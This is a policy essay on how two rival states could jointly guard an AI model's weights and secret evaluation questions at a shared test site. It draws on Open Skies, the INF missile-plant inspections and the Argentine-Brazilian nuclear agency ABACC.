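Using several sites also helps against spying if A and B draw one by lot just before each test. With three sites, a dishonest host would have a one in three chance of receiving any particular model, but over ten tests it would have a 98 percent chance of receiving at least one. Drawing lots would therefore protect a single very valuable model better than a long series of models.

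A host that never holds keys or enters the inner room has far fewer ways to steal. A and B could also hire an operator from another country, which Estonia did not do, so that the host would not control the pumps and switchboards. The host could still pressure the operator's local staff.

Penalties should deter a host from seizing machines or refusing visas, because A and B would know who did it. They are much less likely to deter secret help. If stolen weights were worth $1 billion to the host and the chance of getting caught was 5 percent, the penalty would have to exceed $20 billion. The Crypto AG operation stayed secret for 50 years after the CIA and West Germany's BND bought the company, and Switzerland faced almost no diplomatic consequences when it was exposed.

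### A host that both capitals could accept

Harack and colleagues expect the choice of location to be a key part of the negotiations, but they describe the host only as a state not strongly aligned with either side. Luxembourg would fail that test because it belongs to NATO. Switzerland is in no alliance, but its government put an American intelligence service on its list of approved partners. Beijing would presumably want to see the equivalent list for any proposed host. Washington would ask who supplied the host's telephone network and power equipment, and how much the host owed Chinese banks.

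Almost any country with a reliable grid will have close ties to one of the two rival states. A country that depends heavily on both may be a better choice than one that depends on neither, since it would have a lot to lose if either caught it cheating. Each rival could strike unacceptable countries off a list and let the model's owner, which has the most to lose from a bad choice, pick from the rest.

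A signed host agreement would show that at least one government would accept the necessary limits. It would have to give the guards immunity, require both states' consent for every entry, and bar the host's intelligence service from working with anyone against the site. It would also need to name an official outside that service who may inspect its files. Such inspections might have exposed the Crypto AG arrangement earlier, though the Swiss service had destroyed some of its records.

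A trial in which the host plays the attacker would reveal more about secrecy. A and B would set up a mock site with a public model and give the host's team every power a government has. The team could delay visas, order safety inspections, cut the electricity, rent the building next door and recruit the operator's staff. In some rounds, A would secretly help the host's team while B's guards tried to notice, and in others they would swap roles. The host might hold back its best methods, so A and B should also run rounds in which their own intelligence services play the host. If B's guards could not tell when A was helping, B would have little reason to bring its real questions to that country.

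## What Open Skies and the missile-plant inspections show about shared instruments and escorts

Rivals have already done some of what joint custody would require of A and B. Since 2002, members of the Treaty on Open Skies have flown camera planes over one another's territory. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and under it each country stationed resident inspectors outside a missile plant in the other. As with the Cold War seismic stations, the visitors needed an instrument they could trust, and the hosts needed to know it recorded only what they had agreed to.

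### How an Open Skies flight works

1. The treaty permits four kinds of sensor and caps the detail each may record. Still and video cameras may resolve objects 30 centimeters apart, thermal infrared sensors 50 centimeters, and imaging radar 3 meters.
2. Before a state uses a new aircraft or sensor, experts from the other members examine it on the ground and in the air. They fly it over test patterns of known size to find the lowest height at which it stays within the limit. A camera that resolves 30 centimeters from 3,000 meters up would resolve about 15 from half that height, so each sensor gets a minimum height.
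3. The observing state gives at least 72 hours' notice. When its aircraft lands, the host's experts have up to eight hours to check that it is the one they certified and carries nothing extra. Covers that open only from outside keep the cameras from recording on the way there.
4. The host may insist on supplying a certified aircraft of its own, which is known as the taxi option. The observing state then does the inspecting.
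5. The observers submit a route. The host can propose changes for weather or flight safety but can't deny access to any part of its territory, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). Its officials fly along.
6. The two states process the images together and each keeps a copy. Any other member can buy one.

Under Open Skies, the risk each side faces depends on who supplies the aircraft. The host worries about a hidden sensor if the observers bring it, while under the taxi option, where the host supplies it, the observers worry about a camera that fails over the places they most want to see. The treaty gives whichever side did not supply the aircraft the right to inspect it. In practice, the observing state has usually brought its own.

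The pictures are not especially sharp. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017) points out that commercial satellites already offered 25-centimeter images. The host can use the 72 hours' notice to suspend any sensitive activity. The treaty still gave its members, including states with no spy satellites, pictures that all of them accepted as genuine.

### The arguments over Russia's digital cameras

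Every member that takes part in certifying a new aircraft must approve it, so each has a veto. The United States nearly used its veto in 2014, when Russia wanted to replace film with digital cameras on its An-30 aircraft. Some members of Congress's intelligence committees worried that the new equipment would help Russia gather intelligence. The United States eventually agreed, and the An-30 got its certificate that year.

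The argument resumed in September 2018 over a newer aircraft, the Tu-214. According to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Denies Russian Plane Permission for Reconnaissance Flights, Official Says* (2018), experts from 22 other countries had spent ten days examining it outside Moscow and were ready to approve it, but the head of the American delegation refused to sign. The United States reversed its decision later that month.

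Digital cameras are harder to certify than film because software controls what they record, and someone can change the software afterwards. Almost all the equipment in A and B's rack would have the same problem. They would also have to certify new equipment often, since chip makers bring out new accelerators every year or two. Russia could keep flying its old aircraft while the members argued about the new one, but A and B might not be able to keep using old hardware if A's latest model ran properly only on the latest chips.

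The United States and Russia both left the treaty even though its cameras were certified. The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave and did so that November. It accused Russia of limiting flights over Kaliningrad, refusing them near Georgia's breakaway regions, and blocking one over a military exercise in 2019. American officials also said Russia was using the images to plan attacks on infrastructure. Russia left in December 2021. It said the American exit had upset the treaty's balance and that the remaining members would not guarantee to withhold their images of Russia from the United States.

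The two governments disagreed over where the aircraft could fly and who would see the pictures afterwards, but neither said the other had altered a camera. A and B could have the same disagreement even if the rack were sound, for example if A refused to let B test for a dangerous ability or if B passed the result to an ally.

### Two teams at two factory gates

The Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20, a missile the INF Treaty banned, at a plant in Votkinsk. The plant was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed and which traveled in a similar canister and railcar. American inspectors watched the plant to make sure that no SS-20s were leaving disguised as SS-25s. In return, Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II.

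*On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 2019), an official American history completed in 1993, describes how the teams lived and worked. Each team could keep up to 30 people on duty, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence and check vehicles coming out, but they could not enter the plant.

| | Votkinsk | Magna |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | American | Soviet |
| First team, July 1988 | 24 people | 22 people |
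| Vehicles that got a closer look | Railcars, and trucks with cargo sections, at least 14 meters long | Those with room for cargo at least 3.25 meters long and 1.02 meters across |
| Main tool for measuring vehicles | Infrared sensors linked to a computer | A pole with black and white stripes |
| Television cameras in 1989 | 28 | 4 |
| X-ray machine | CargoScan, from 1990 | None |

The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported the figures for cameras and the striped pole. The Soviets could have brought an X-ray machine too, but chose not to. Both sides had the same rights but didn't have to use the same equipment, which would suit A and B if one trusted electronics and the other preferred to have people measure by hand.

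Host-country escorts were part of the daily routine. At Votkinsk, American policy was for inspectors to work in pairs, and Soviet escorts with interpreters attended every measurement. One person from each side signed the figures. During short-notice inspections at other missile sites, the host's escort took the photographs with the visitors' instant camera, which produced two prints so that each side could keep one.

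The escorts also controlled the inspectors' free time. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces a letter from Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who worked at Votkinsk from 1991. She describes 30 people living on about two and a half acres. They had to ask a full day ahead to leave, were often refused, and always went out with an escort. Inspectors watched the gate in 12-hour shifts.

Relations could still become close. The Moscow Times (2012) reports that some people who met through the inspections became lasting friends, and some married. The Soviet defense ministry had hired young language graduates to help with the Americans. These relationships probably made the work easier, but at a site holding A's weights, a marriage between one of B's guards and one of A's interpreters would worry both intelligence services. A and B could rotate their guards often, as the Soviets did with their team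 leaders at Magna, who usually stayed about two months.

The INF inspectors left in 2001. The Americans stayed on at Votkinsk under another treaty, START, until it expired in December 2009.

### An X-ray picture with the middle left out

The second stage of an SS-20 was 2.87 meters long, and that of an SS-25 was 3.07 meters. The Americans had to detect that 20-centimeter difference through a closed canister, and the Soviets didn't want them to see how the SS-25 worked. The American solution was CargoScan, an X-ray machine big enough to scan a railcar.

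In December 1989 the two governments signed detailed rules for using it, which are in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. A scan was to go roughly like this:

1. The Soviets marked the railcar to show where the beam should go on and off. They told the Americans how high to set the X-ray sensors, and they could shield any part of the missile that was off limits.
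2. Soviet staff attached small radiation detectors to the car, both inside and outside the permitted area. Beforehand, the two sides had set the detectors to zero together and tested two of them, picked at random, with a known dose.
3. The Americans pulled the car past the beam. The picture could include only the second stage and short margins at its ends, and it had to leave out a band 139 centimeters high through the middle of the missile.
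4. Both sides read the detectors. If the beam had strayed, the Americans erased the picture while the Soviets watched, and scanned again.
5. An inspector and an escort signed two printed copies.

Each pixel covered 7.2 millimeters, so the difference between the missiles was about 28 pixels. That was more than enough for measuring a length, and the outline of the casing revealed little about what was inside.

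The detectors in step 2 were probably the cleverest part. The Americans owned and ran the X-ray machine, but the Soviets could use the detectors to check where it had been aimed. They could also measure the beam's power with their own equipment. A could similarly listen for leaks from B's inner room, but A's receivers might pick up B's questions. The Soviet detectors were much safer to allow because they recorded only a dose of radiation.

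The memorandum also covered breakdowns. If the Americans couldn't repair CargoScan within four hours, the railcar could leave without a scan. But if the Soviets or an event beyond anyone's control had caused the fault, the car had to wait. This rule gave each side a reason to keep the machine working. It would be harder to apply to a rack of accelerators, because the two states might never agree on who caused a fault.

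### The railcar dispute of March 1990

Despite the rules, a crisis arose when the scanner was ready. In late February 1990, Soviet officials at Votkinsk raised objections about radiation safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of data on magnetic tape. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, replied that the treaty and the new memorandum already allowed the scans.

On March 1 a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. Peterson asked to scan it, but the Soviets refused because they had not yet agreed that CargoScan was ready for use. The two sides moved the car into a building in the American compound, where the Americans watched it continuously for eight days. On the evening of March 9 the Soviets announced that they were taking the car away.

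Peterson protested, had photographs taken, and asked the Soviets to open the canister, which they did. The treaty allowed the Americans eight such openings a year. Later that day two more missiles left after only a manual inspection. Secretary of State James Baker complained to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both capitals spent five days at the plant. They agreed on changes to CargoScan that met the Soviet concerns without weakening it, and the machine was in use by the end of March.

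Getting there had taken 22 months from the treaty's entry into force, although the Soviets had agreed to let the Americans set up their monitoring system within six months. The Moscow Times (2015) describes CargoScan as the only part of the verification system that fell behind schedule. Opponents of the treaty in Washington, such as Senator Jesse Helms, cited the delay as evidence that nobody could verify such agreements.

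A and B should therefore expect to argue about an instrument even after they have signed the rules for it. The Americans had shown a Soviet delegation a full-scale model in New Mexico in April 1988, months before building began at Votkinsk, and the dispute still happened. Opening the canisters was a useful fallback because it let the Americans look into the first car without the X-ray machine. A and B would need a fallback too, perhaps a smaller test that both had already accepted. It would not be sensible for them to copy the eight-day wait, because a missile can safely sit in a sealed car under guard, but each extra day with the weights in the rack gives a thief more time to steal them.

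### Rules that A and B could borrow

The memorandum's procedure for neutron detectors, which inspectors used at missile bases, is a good model for small instruments. The inspecting side had to bring three, and the host picked one to buy. The host then had 30 days to decide whether to accept that type. The other two stayed in sealed containers in a store that neither side could enter alone. As in the later trials with warhead-measuring equipment, the visitors couldn't know which unit the host would take away and study. A and B could use this procedure to buy the small processor that limits the verdict to one bit, and a month should be ample to examine it.

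The memorandum also covered suspected tampering. If either side judged that someone had interfered with all the stored containers, the inspectors could use a new detector they had brought, once the host had examined it. If the containers were intact but the detectors inside didn't work, the host got at most 12 extra hours to examine a replacement. The inspection could go ahead without proof of who was responsible. A and B could keep spare network parts on the same terms, though they would need far longer than 12 hours to examine a spare accelerator.

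For larger shipments to the two plants, the inspecting side sent a list of contents at least ten days ahead. The host examined the equipment, then both sides sealed the crates and later checked the seals together at the plant. Installation could begin only after both had signed an inventory. The host could watch the equipment being set up and used, and could have it removed if it turned out to do anything unconnected with the inspection. The right to have equipment removed would need limits at the test site, because almost any computer can do something unconnected with the test.

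The INF Treaty also dealt with some of the difficulties over guards. Its inspection rules, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, let the host reject any proposed resident inspector within 20 days. Accepted inspectors had most of a diplomat's immunity from arrest and prosecution, and the host's officials could not enter their living quarters. A treaty for the test site could use nearly the same wording to protect guards from the host's police.

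The secrecy rule is a worse model. Inspectors could not disclose what they had learned, even after leaving the job, without their own government's permission. The rule kept information from the public but left inspectors free to tell their own intelligence service everything. A would want B's guards to keep some things from B, and the INF Treaty had no rule meant to ensure that.

Reciprocity helped sustain the arrangement. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up the treatment of their colleagues in Magna, Utah, and the American commanders flew there to see for themselves. Each side knew that a petty restriction at one plant could provoke retaliation at the other. If A and B each tested the other's model under the same rules, B would have a reason not to invent faults in A's equipment. The incentive would be weaker if only one of them had a model worth stealing.

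### Shared photographs and secret questions

An Open Skies member that doubts a photograph can compare it with satellite images or fly over the same place with another aircraft. The test at the shared site is meant to release only a pass or a fail, so A and B would have almost nothing to compare.

They could recover part of this advantage by copying the test patterns that Open Skies aircraft fly over. The program would mix public questions with B's secret ones. A would already have run the public questions on its own machines, with settings that make the answers repeatable, and deposited a hash of each answer. After the test, the program would release the hashes of the rack's answers to the public questions only. If someone had rigged the rack to change 2 percent of answers at random, 150 public questions would expose it about 95 percent of the time. But they would not expose a rack that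 changed only the answers about power grids, unless some of the public questions were about power grids.

The resolution cap is also of limited use for the test. CargoScan's permitted picture was harmless because it didn't show the inside of the missile, which was what the Soviets cared about. If the canister was about 2 meters across, the picture had around 40,000 pixels. At one byte per pixel, a file of that size could hold 80 of B's 500-character questions. The cap on a photograph limits what the camera can capture, and spare capacity in the file does little harm, but in the test A and B would have to account for every bit, as they would with a signed verdict.

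### A missile at the gate and a file in a pocket

Votkinsk was also easier to guard because the inspectors were looking for something large. They could let any railcar shorter than 14 meters pass unchecked, since a complete SS-20 would not fit inside. A solid-state drive that holds A's entire model fits in a coat pocket, so guards at the test site would have to check everything.

Checking a sample works well for missiles but badly for copied model weights. Suppose the plant shipped 80 canisters a year and ten of them held banned missiles. The eight openings would catch at least one about 67 percent of the time. If only one canister held a banned missile, the chance would fall to 10 percent, but a single extra missile would hardly have changed the balance between two states with thousands of warheads. A single copy of A's weights, however, would give B the whole model.

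A missile that gets past the gate undetected also still needs a base, a launcher and a crew, so a satellite or an informer may reveal it years later. The owner can then destroy it while inspectors watch. But B could keep A's weights in an ordinary data center, and even if A found out, B could never show that it had deleted every copy.

The inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna worked outside the fence, while the secrets stayed inside the plant. Most of what came out was in sealed containers, which the inspectors measured from a few steps away. At a shared test site, visitors would be in the same room as the secret. The escorting at Votkinsk therefore shows that rivals can supervise each other for years without the arrangement breaking down, but it is much weaker evidence that an escort would notice someone opening a server.

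### No reported tampering

There appears to be no public report that anyone tampered with the instruments in either regime. Harahan's account of the portal inspections up to 1991 includes the CargoScan dispute, which was about how and when to use a machine that both sides could see. The published complaints about Open Skies are about access, permission and the use of images.

Baker found no known major failures in the verification systems of the INF Treaty and its successors, and reports that they detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This record concerns banned weapons, so it offers little evidence about altered instruments. The plant-gate inspections also played no part in one of the best-known accusations. In 2014, 13 years after the last INF inspectors had gone home, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United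 States left the treaty over the issue in 2019.

The silence is stronger evidence against tampering if someone was likely to find tampering and announce it. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10 percent suspicion that one side secretly altered an instrument. If the other side had a 90 percent chance of finding and announcing such a change, the silence should lower the suspicion to about 1 percent, compared with about 7 percent if the chance was only 30 percent.

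The lower figure may be closer to the truth. The Soviet bugs in the American embassy's typewriters went undetected for about eight years, even though the staff had good reason to look for them. A government that found an altered sensor might also have kept quiet to protect its methods, to feed the other side false information, or to save a treaty it valued.

The two sides also had less to gain from tampering than A or B would. A rigged CargoScan might have let a few banned missiles through or revealed some details of the SS-25, while a rigged rack could leak a frontier model. So even if nobody tampered with the instruments in Utah or Votkinsk, a state might still tamper with the rack.

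## What the Argentine-Brazilian nuclear agency shows about rivals running custody together

In 1991 Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency to inspect the nuclear plants of both countries, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). The inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna, by contrast, worked for their own governments. The two countries run ABACC without a neutral manager, from an office in Rio de Janeiro. It is the closest existing precedent for an agency that A and B could run together to guard A's model and B's questions.

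### From secret plants to mutual visits

For much of the 1970s both countries had military governments, and both stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Argentina secretly built a uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu and announced it in 1983. Brazil's navy developed its own centrifuges, and in 1987 the government announced that it could enrich uranium. Each government told the other before making its announcement.

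Argentina and Brazil had been talking for years before they created their joint nuclear agency. Physics Today traces the contacts to a nuclear cooperation agreement between the two military presidents in 1980, which led to informal meetings of technical experts. Their elected successors, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, signed a declaration in 1985 that committed both countries to peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Sarney visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Alfonsín visited the Brazilian navy's enrichment site the following year. Scientists from the two countries designed the system of mutual inspections, and officials later wrote it into agreements, according to VeSPoTec's *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification*.

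The bilateral agreement that created ABACC took effect in December 1991. That month Argentina, Brazil and ABACC also signed a four-party agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which came into force in March 1994. ABACC began inspecting in 1992, so the two countries checked each other for nearly two years before the four-party agreement applied.

### How the two countries share control

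Argentina and Brazil each hold two of the four seats on the commission that governs ABACC, so neither can outvote the other. The secretariat, which does the daily work, has six officers from each country. The secretary and deputy secretary swap posts every year.

Each country nominates inspectors from its own nuclear industry to inspect the other's plants. The secretariat calls them up for particular missions rather than employing them full-time. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) argues that working in the industry makes them more effective. A and B would gain the same advantage from using engineers who run large models for a living, but those engineers would also know which of A's secrets were worth remembering.

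A common accounting system covers all nuclear material in both countries. Each country reports what it holds and what has moved, and inspectors compare these reports with the plants' records and with what they measure on site. Seals and cameras help show whether anything moved between visits. If someone defeated a seal and took uranium, the next measurement should show that it was missing.

| 2024 | Argentina | Brazil |
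|---|---|---|
| Facilities under inspection | 50 | 25 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 |
| Unannounced inspections, included above | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to check a plant against its declared design | 39 | 22 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 |
| Inspectors the country supplied | 47 | 53 |
| Inspectors called up | 28 | 27 |

ABACC, the Argentine-Brazilian nuclear agency, reports that it had 98 inspectors and carried out 119 inspections in 2025. Brazil received more than twice as many inspector-days as Argentina, mostly because its Angra 2 power station moved used fuel into dry storage between April and September, which required inspectors to be there almost continuously. Two states can therefore have equal control of an agency even if it inspects one of them more than the other.

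ABACC is small. The annual report does not give a budget, but the secretariat had only twelve officers and eleven support staff, and 543 inspector-days is about what two or three people would work in a year. Guarding A and B's rack would take far more labor. Two guards from each state on each of three daily shifts would use 360 person-days in a 30-day month, two thirds of ABACC's inspection effort for all of 2024.

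### Shared cameras and separate conclusions

ABACC and the IAEA inspect many plants together and share much of the equipment. Of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries at the end of 2024, ABACC owned 47. The agencies also use the same software to audit records, and at four power stations the equipment sends fault alerts remotely, so technicians can repair it before there is a gap in the record.

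ABACC and the IAEA then each reach their own conclusion. For 2024, the ABACC secretariat found no evidence that either country had broken the bilateral agreement, but the IAEA does not have to accept that finding.

A and B could do the same with the records from a shared site. Both could approve the cameras and receive the same footage, then decide separately whether to accept the test. They would avoid arguing over the wording of a joint verdict, though a fault in a shared camera would mislead both.

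### The panels at Resende

The best-known dispute over inspections in Brazil concerned centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it as a gas. In early 2004 IAEA inspectors found that Brazil had hidden parts of the site and equipment at a new enrichment plant in Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites*. Panels about two meters high surrounded the centrifuges. In April the inspectors could watch uranium arrive and leave but could not see many of the centrifuges' parts.

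Brazil said it was protecting an industrial secret. A Brazilian official told TerraDaily that magnets held the spinning part at both ends, without an axle, and that he believed no other country had managed this. He also said inspectors had accepted the same panels at Brazil's pilot plant.

Critics suspected that Brazil used the panels to hide where its centrifuges came from. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* calls this more likely and doubts that Brazil feared a leak from the IAEA. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* reports persistent rumors that Brazil had covertly obtained a German or Pakistani design, although a Brazilian minister called the technology entirely Brazilian. An outsider could not tell whether Brazil was protecting a trade secret or hiding a theft, because the panels would do both. B would have the same difficulty with any part of A's software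 that A blacked out.

Inspectors can learn a lot about an enrichment plant without seeing the machines. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and what goes in has to come out. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which is 0.711 percent uranium-235, and turns it into fuel at 4 percent and waste at 0.3 percent. The amount of fuel should be:

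1,000 × (0.711 − 0.3) ÷ (4 − 0.3) ≈ 111 kilograms

The other 889 kilograms should be waste. If the operator hid 10 kilograms of the fuel, the total would be 10 kilograms short, including 0.4 kilograms of uranium-235. In practice, some uranium always sticks to the equipment. The Wisconsin Project warned that the unaccounted amount at Resende could be considerable, whereas the pilot plant had too few centrifuges for it to matter much.

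The calculation would also miss unrecorded uranium that entered and left through a hidden pipe. An operator might reconnect the centrifuges to make bomb-grade material. Inspectors therefore had good reason to see the plumbing. On October 19 Brazil let them see the pipes and valves but kept the panels over other parts, according to the Arms Control Association.

An IAEA team visited again on November 16–18. Brazil's science minister then said that the agency had verified the plant's design, but the IAEA was still assessing how to inspect it (Los Angeles Times, *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*). The IAEA soon accepted an inspection plan, ending a dispute that had lasted several months (Arms Control Association, 2005). Joint inspections have since become routine, and in December 2025 six ABACC and six IAEA inspectors took a course on procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants, held partly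 at Resende (ABACC, 2025).

A and B could copy the compromise by letting inspectors trace every cable and pipe that leaves the rack, but not see the weights. This arrangement would give them less assurance than it gave the IAEA, because data can be copied out through a power cable and nothing goes missing, whereas uranium gas has to leave through a pipe and its removal creates a shortfall.

Brazil gave way only in part, since the deal covered one plant and left the argument about broader access for later. EBC's *Amorim* (2004) reports that during the dispute Brazil's foreign minister, Celso Amorim, said the country had nothing to hide but would delay signing an additional protocol, which would permit wider inspections, because it did not want to reveal its technology yet.

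### Fuel for a submarine

ABACC and the IAEA now face a harder case, because Brazil is developing a nuclear-powered submarine whose reactor and fuel involve military secrets. Inspectors can't follow the fuel while the submarine is at sea, and inspecting it closely might reveal how the reactor performs. The four-party agreement lets a country use nuclear material in a submarine under special procedures, which the country must agree on with the IAEA.

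Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to begin talks, and sent a first proposal the following May. The IAEA replied that autumn with its own ideas, adapted to protect sensitive information. IAEA (2024) reports four more meetings between May 2023 and November 2024. The three parties also developed a way for inspectors to check the design of a land-based prototype reactor during construction without exposing its secrets, and tried it in September 2024.

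The talks were still going on in 2025 (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*), and nobody appears to have announced an arrangement yet, five years after Brazil's request. Any arrangement will also go to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which includes dozens of countries. Brazil has time to wait, since its submarine is now due in 2038, 13 years late (Petrov, 2026, *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*). A and B could not spend five years on the procedures for one model, because it would be obsolete before they tested it. They would need general rules that covered several generations of models and chips.

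The prototype suggests inspecting each part before anything secret goes into it. A and B could likewise examine the whole rack together while it is empty and agree on what each guard may see once it is loaded.

### The case for copying it

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply ABACC to AI by name. The nearest design is in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), which describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare and monitor large training runs. A "jointly governed technical secretariat" would receive narrowly defined records of chip use and compare them with inventories. If something looked wrong, it could ask for limited access to a site. The structure is close to ABACC's, with records first and visits afterwards, but the secretariat would monitor training rather than test finished models.

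One argument for copying ABACC is that each country both inspects and is inspected, which discourages unreasonable demands, as it did at the missile plants. Both countries also help run ABACC. If A and B copied it, they would have to write one manual that each would accept both as model owner and as evaluating state. That would discourage A from demanding the right to black out most of its code, since B could then do the same.

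Confidence can also grow with practice. Baker points out that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. IAEA inspectors, for instance, began with research reactors and only later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. Baker recommends that states start with a limited system for AI and give it the legal authority to expand quickly. A and B could start with a joint staff that tested only public models. By the time a secret model arrived, the guards would have worked together for a year or two, and both governments would have seen them handle a few disputes.

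An agency like ABACC also doesn't need a neutral host. The plants stay where they are, and ABACC can have its headquarters in Brazil because the secrets aren't kept in its offices. A joint agency for AI could likewise have its offices in A or B and send inspectors to racks in both countries. That would remove the neutral host's opportunities to spy, but each rack would be in one of the rival states, whose government could seize it.

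ABACC has also survived 35 years of changes in government. CEBRI, a Brazilian think tank, attributes this to distance from the foreign ministries, continuity among the technical staff, equal treatment and a shared interest in avoiding a nuclear arms race. A and B could arrange the first three by keeping diplomats out of daily decisions, giving the engineers long appointments even if the guards rotate, and applying the same rules to both states.

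### Where the comparison breaks down

The fourth of CEBRI's conditions may be the hardest to meet. CEBRI doubts that ABACC is a good model for cooperation on critical minerals, because countries compete for profits from minerals, whereas Argentina and Brazil both wanted to avoid a nuclear catastrophe. AI involves both motives. A and B might agree that no model should help terrorists make a weapon and still compete fiercely to build the best one. Daley adds that a state with a large lead in AI may expect to keep it and so have little reason to accept monitoring.

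Argentina and Brazil were also easier partners because they had not fought each other since the 1850s, neither had nuclear weapons, and relations had been improving for a decade before ABACC began. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from earlier security agreements, notes that bilateral deals can avoid the gridlock of larger bodies but may collapse when relations worsen, as the START agreements between the United States and Russia did after the invasion of Ukraine. ABACC has never operated through a crisis like that between its members.

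The IAEA also provides an outside check on ABACC. If ABACC's commission split two against two over a broken seal, the IAEA could still examine the evidence and reach a conclusion. Its involvement also reassures other countries, which might otherwise suspect the two neighbors of covering for each other. No such body exists for AI. A and B could ask technical experts from other states for an opinion when they disagreed, but those experts would need access to the evidence, and some of it might contain the weights or the questions.

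Accounting also works only for material the inspectors know about. Baker reports that IAEA safeguards designed mainly for declared sites repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Likewise, a joint agency that guarded one rack perfectly would not detect a more dangerous model that A was running in an unlisted data center.

The most important difference is that an inventory can reveal stolen uranium but not a copied model. The IAEA measures material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount at which it can't rule out someone building a bomb. For uranium enriched to 4 percent, one significant quantity is 1,875 kilograms, so a thief would need a truck, and the next inventory would show the loss. If someone copied A's weights, the model on the rack would still match its hash.

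Argentina also had little reason to steal Brazil's uranium, because it could produce its own. Only the centrifuge design was worth copying, and Brazil hid that behind panels. In an AI evaluation, by contrast, B may want A's weights very much, and its inspectors would stand beside the machine that holds them.

ABACC can rely heavily on its people. Its secretary, Marco Marzo, calls the inspector the key element of the system. Daley, writing about AI, objects that "trust the inspector" is "not a security architecture". He wants each state to be able to check what inspectors and instruments collected, kept and passed on, and wants engineers to test how much someone could infer by combining many harmless-looking records. He considers it unproven that anyone can do this against a hostile state. A and B could still borrow ABACC's commission, mixed secretariat and pool of part-time inspectors, but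 they would have to make those inspectors search one another at the door, which is seldom necessary in uranium accounting.
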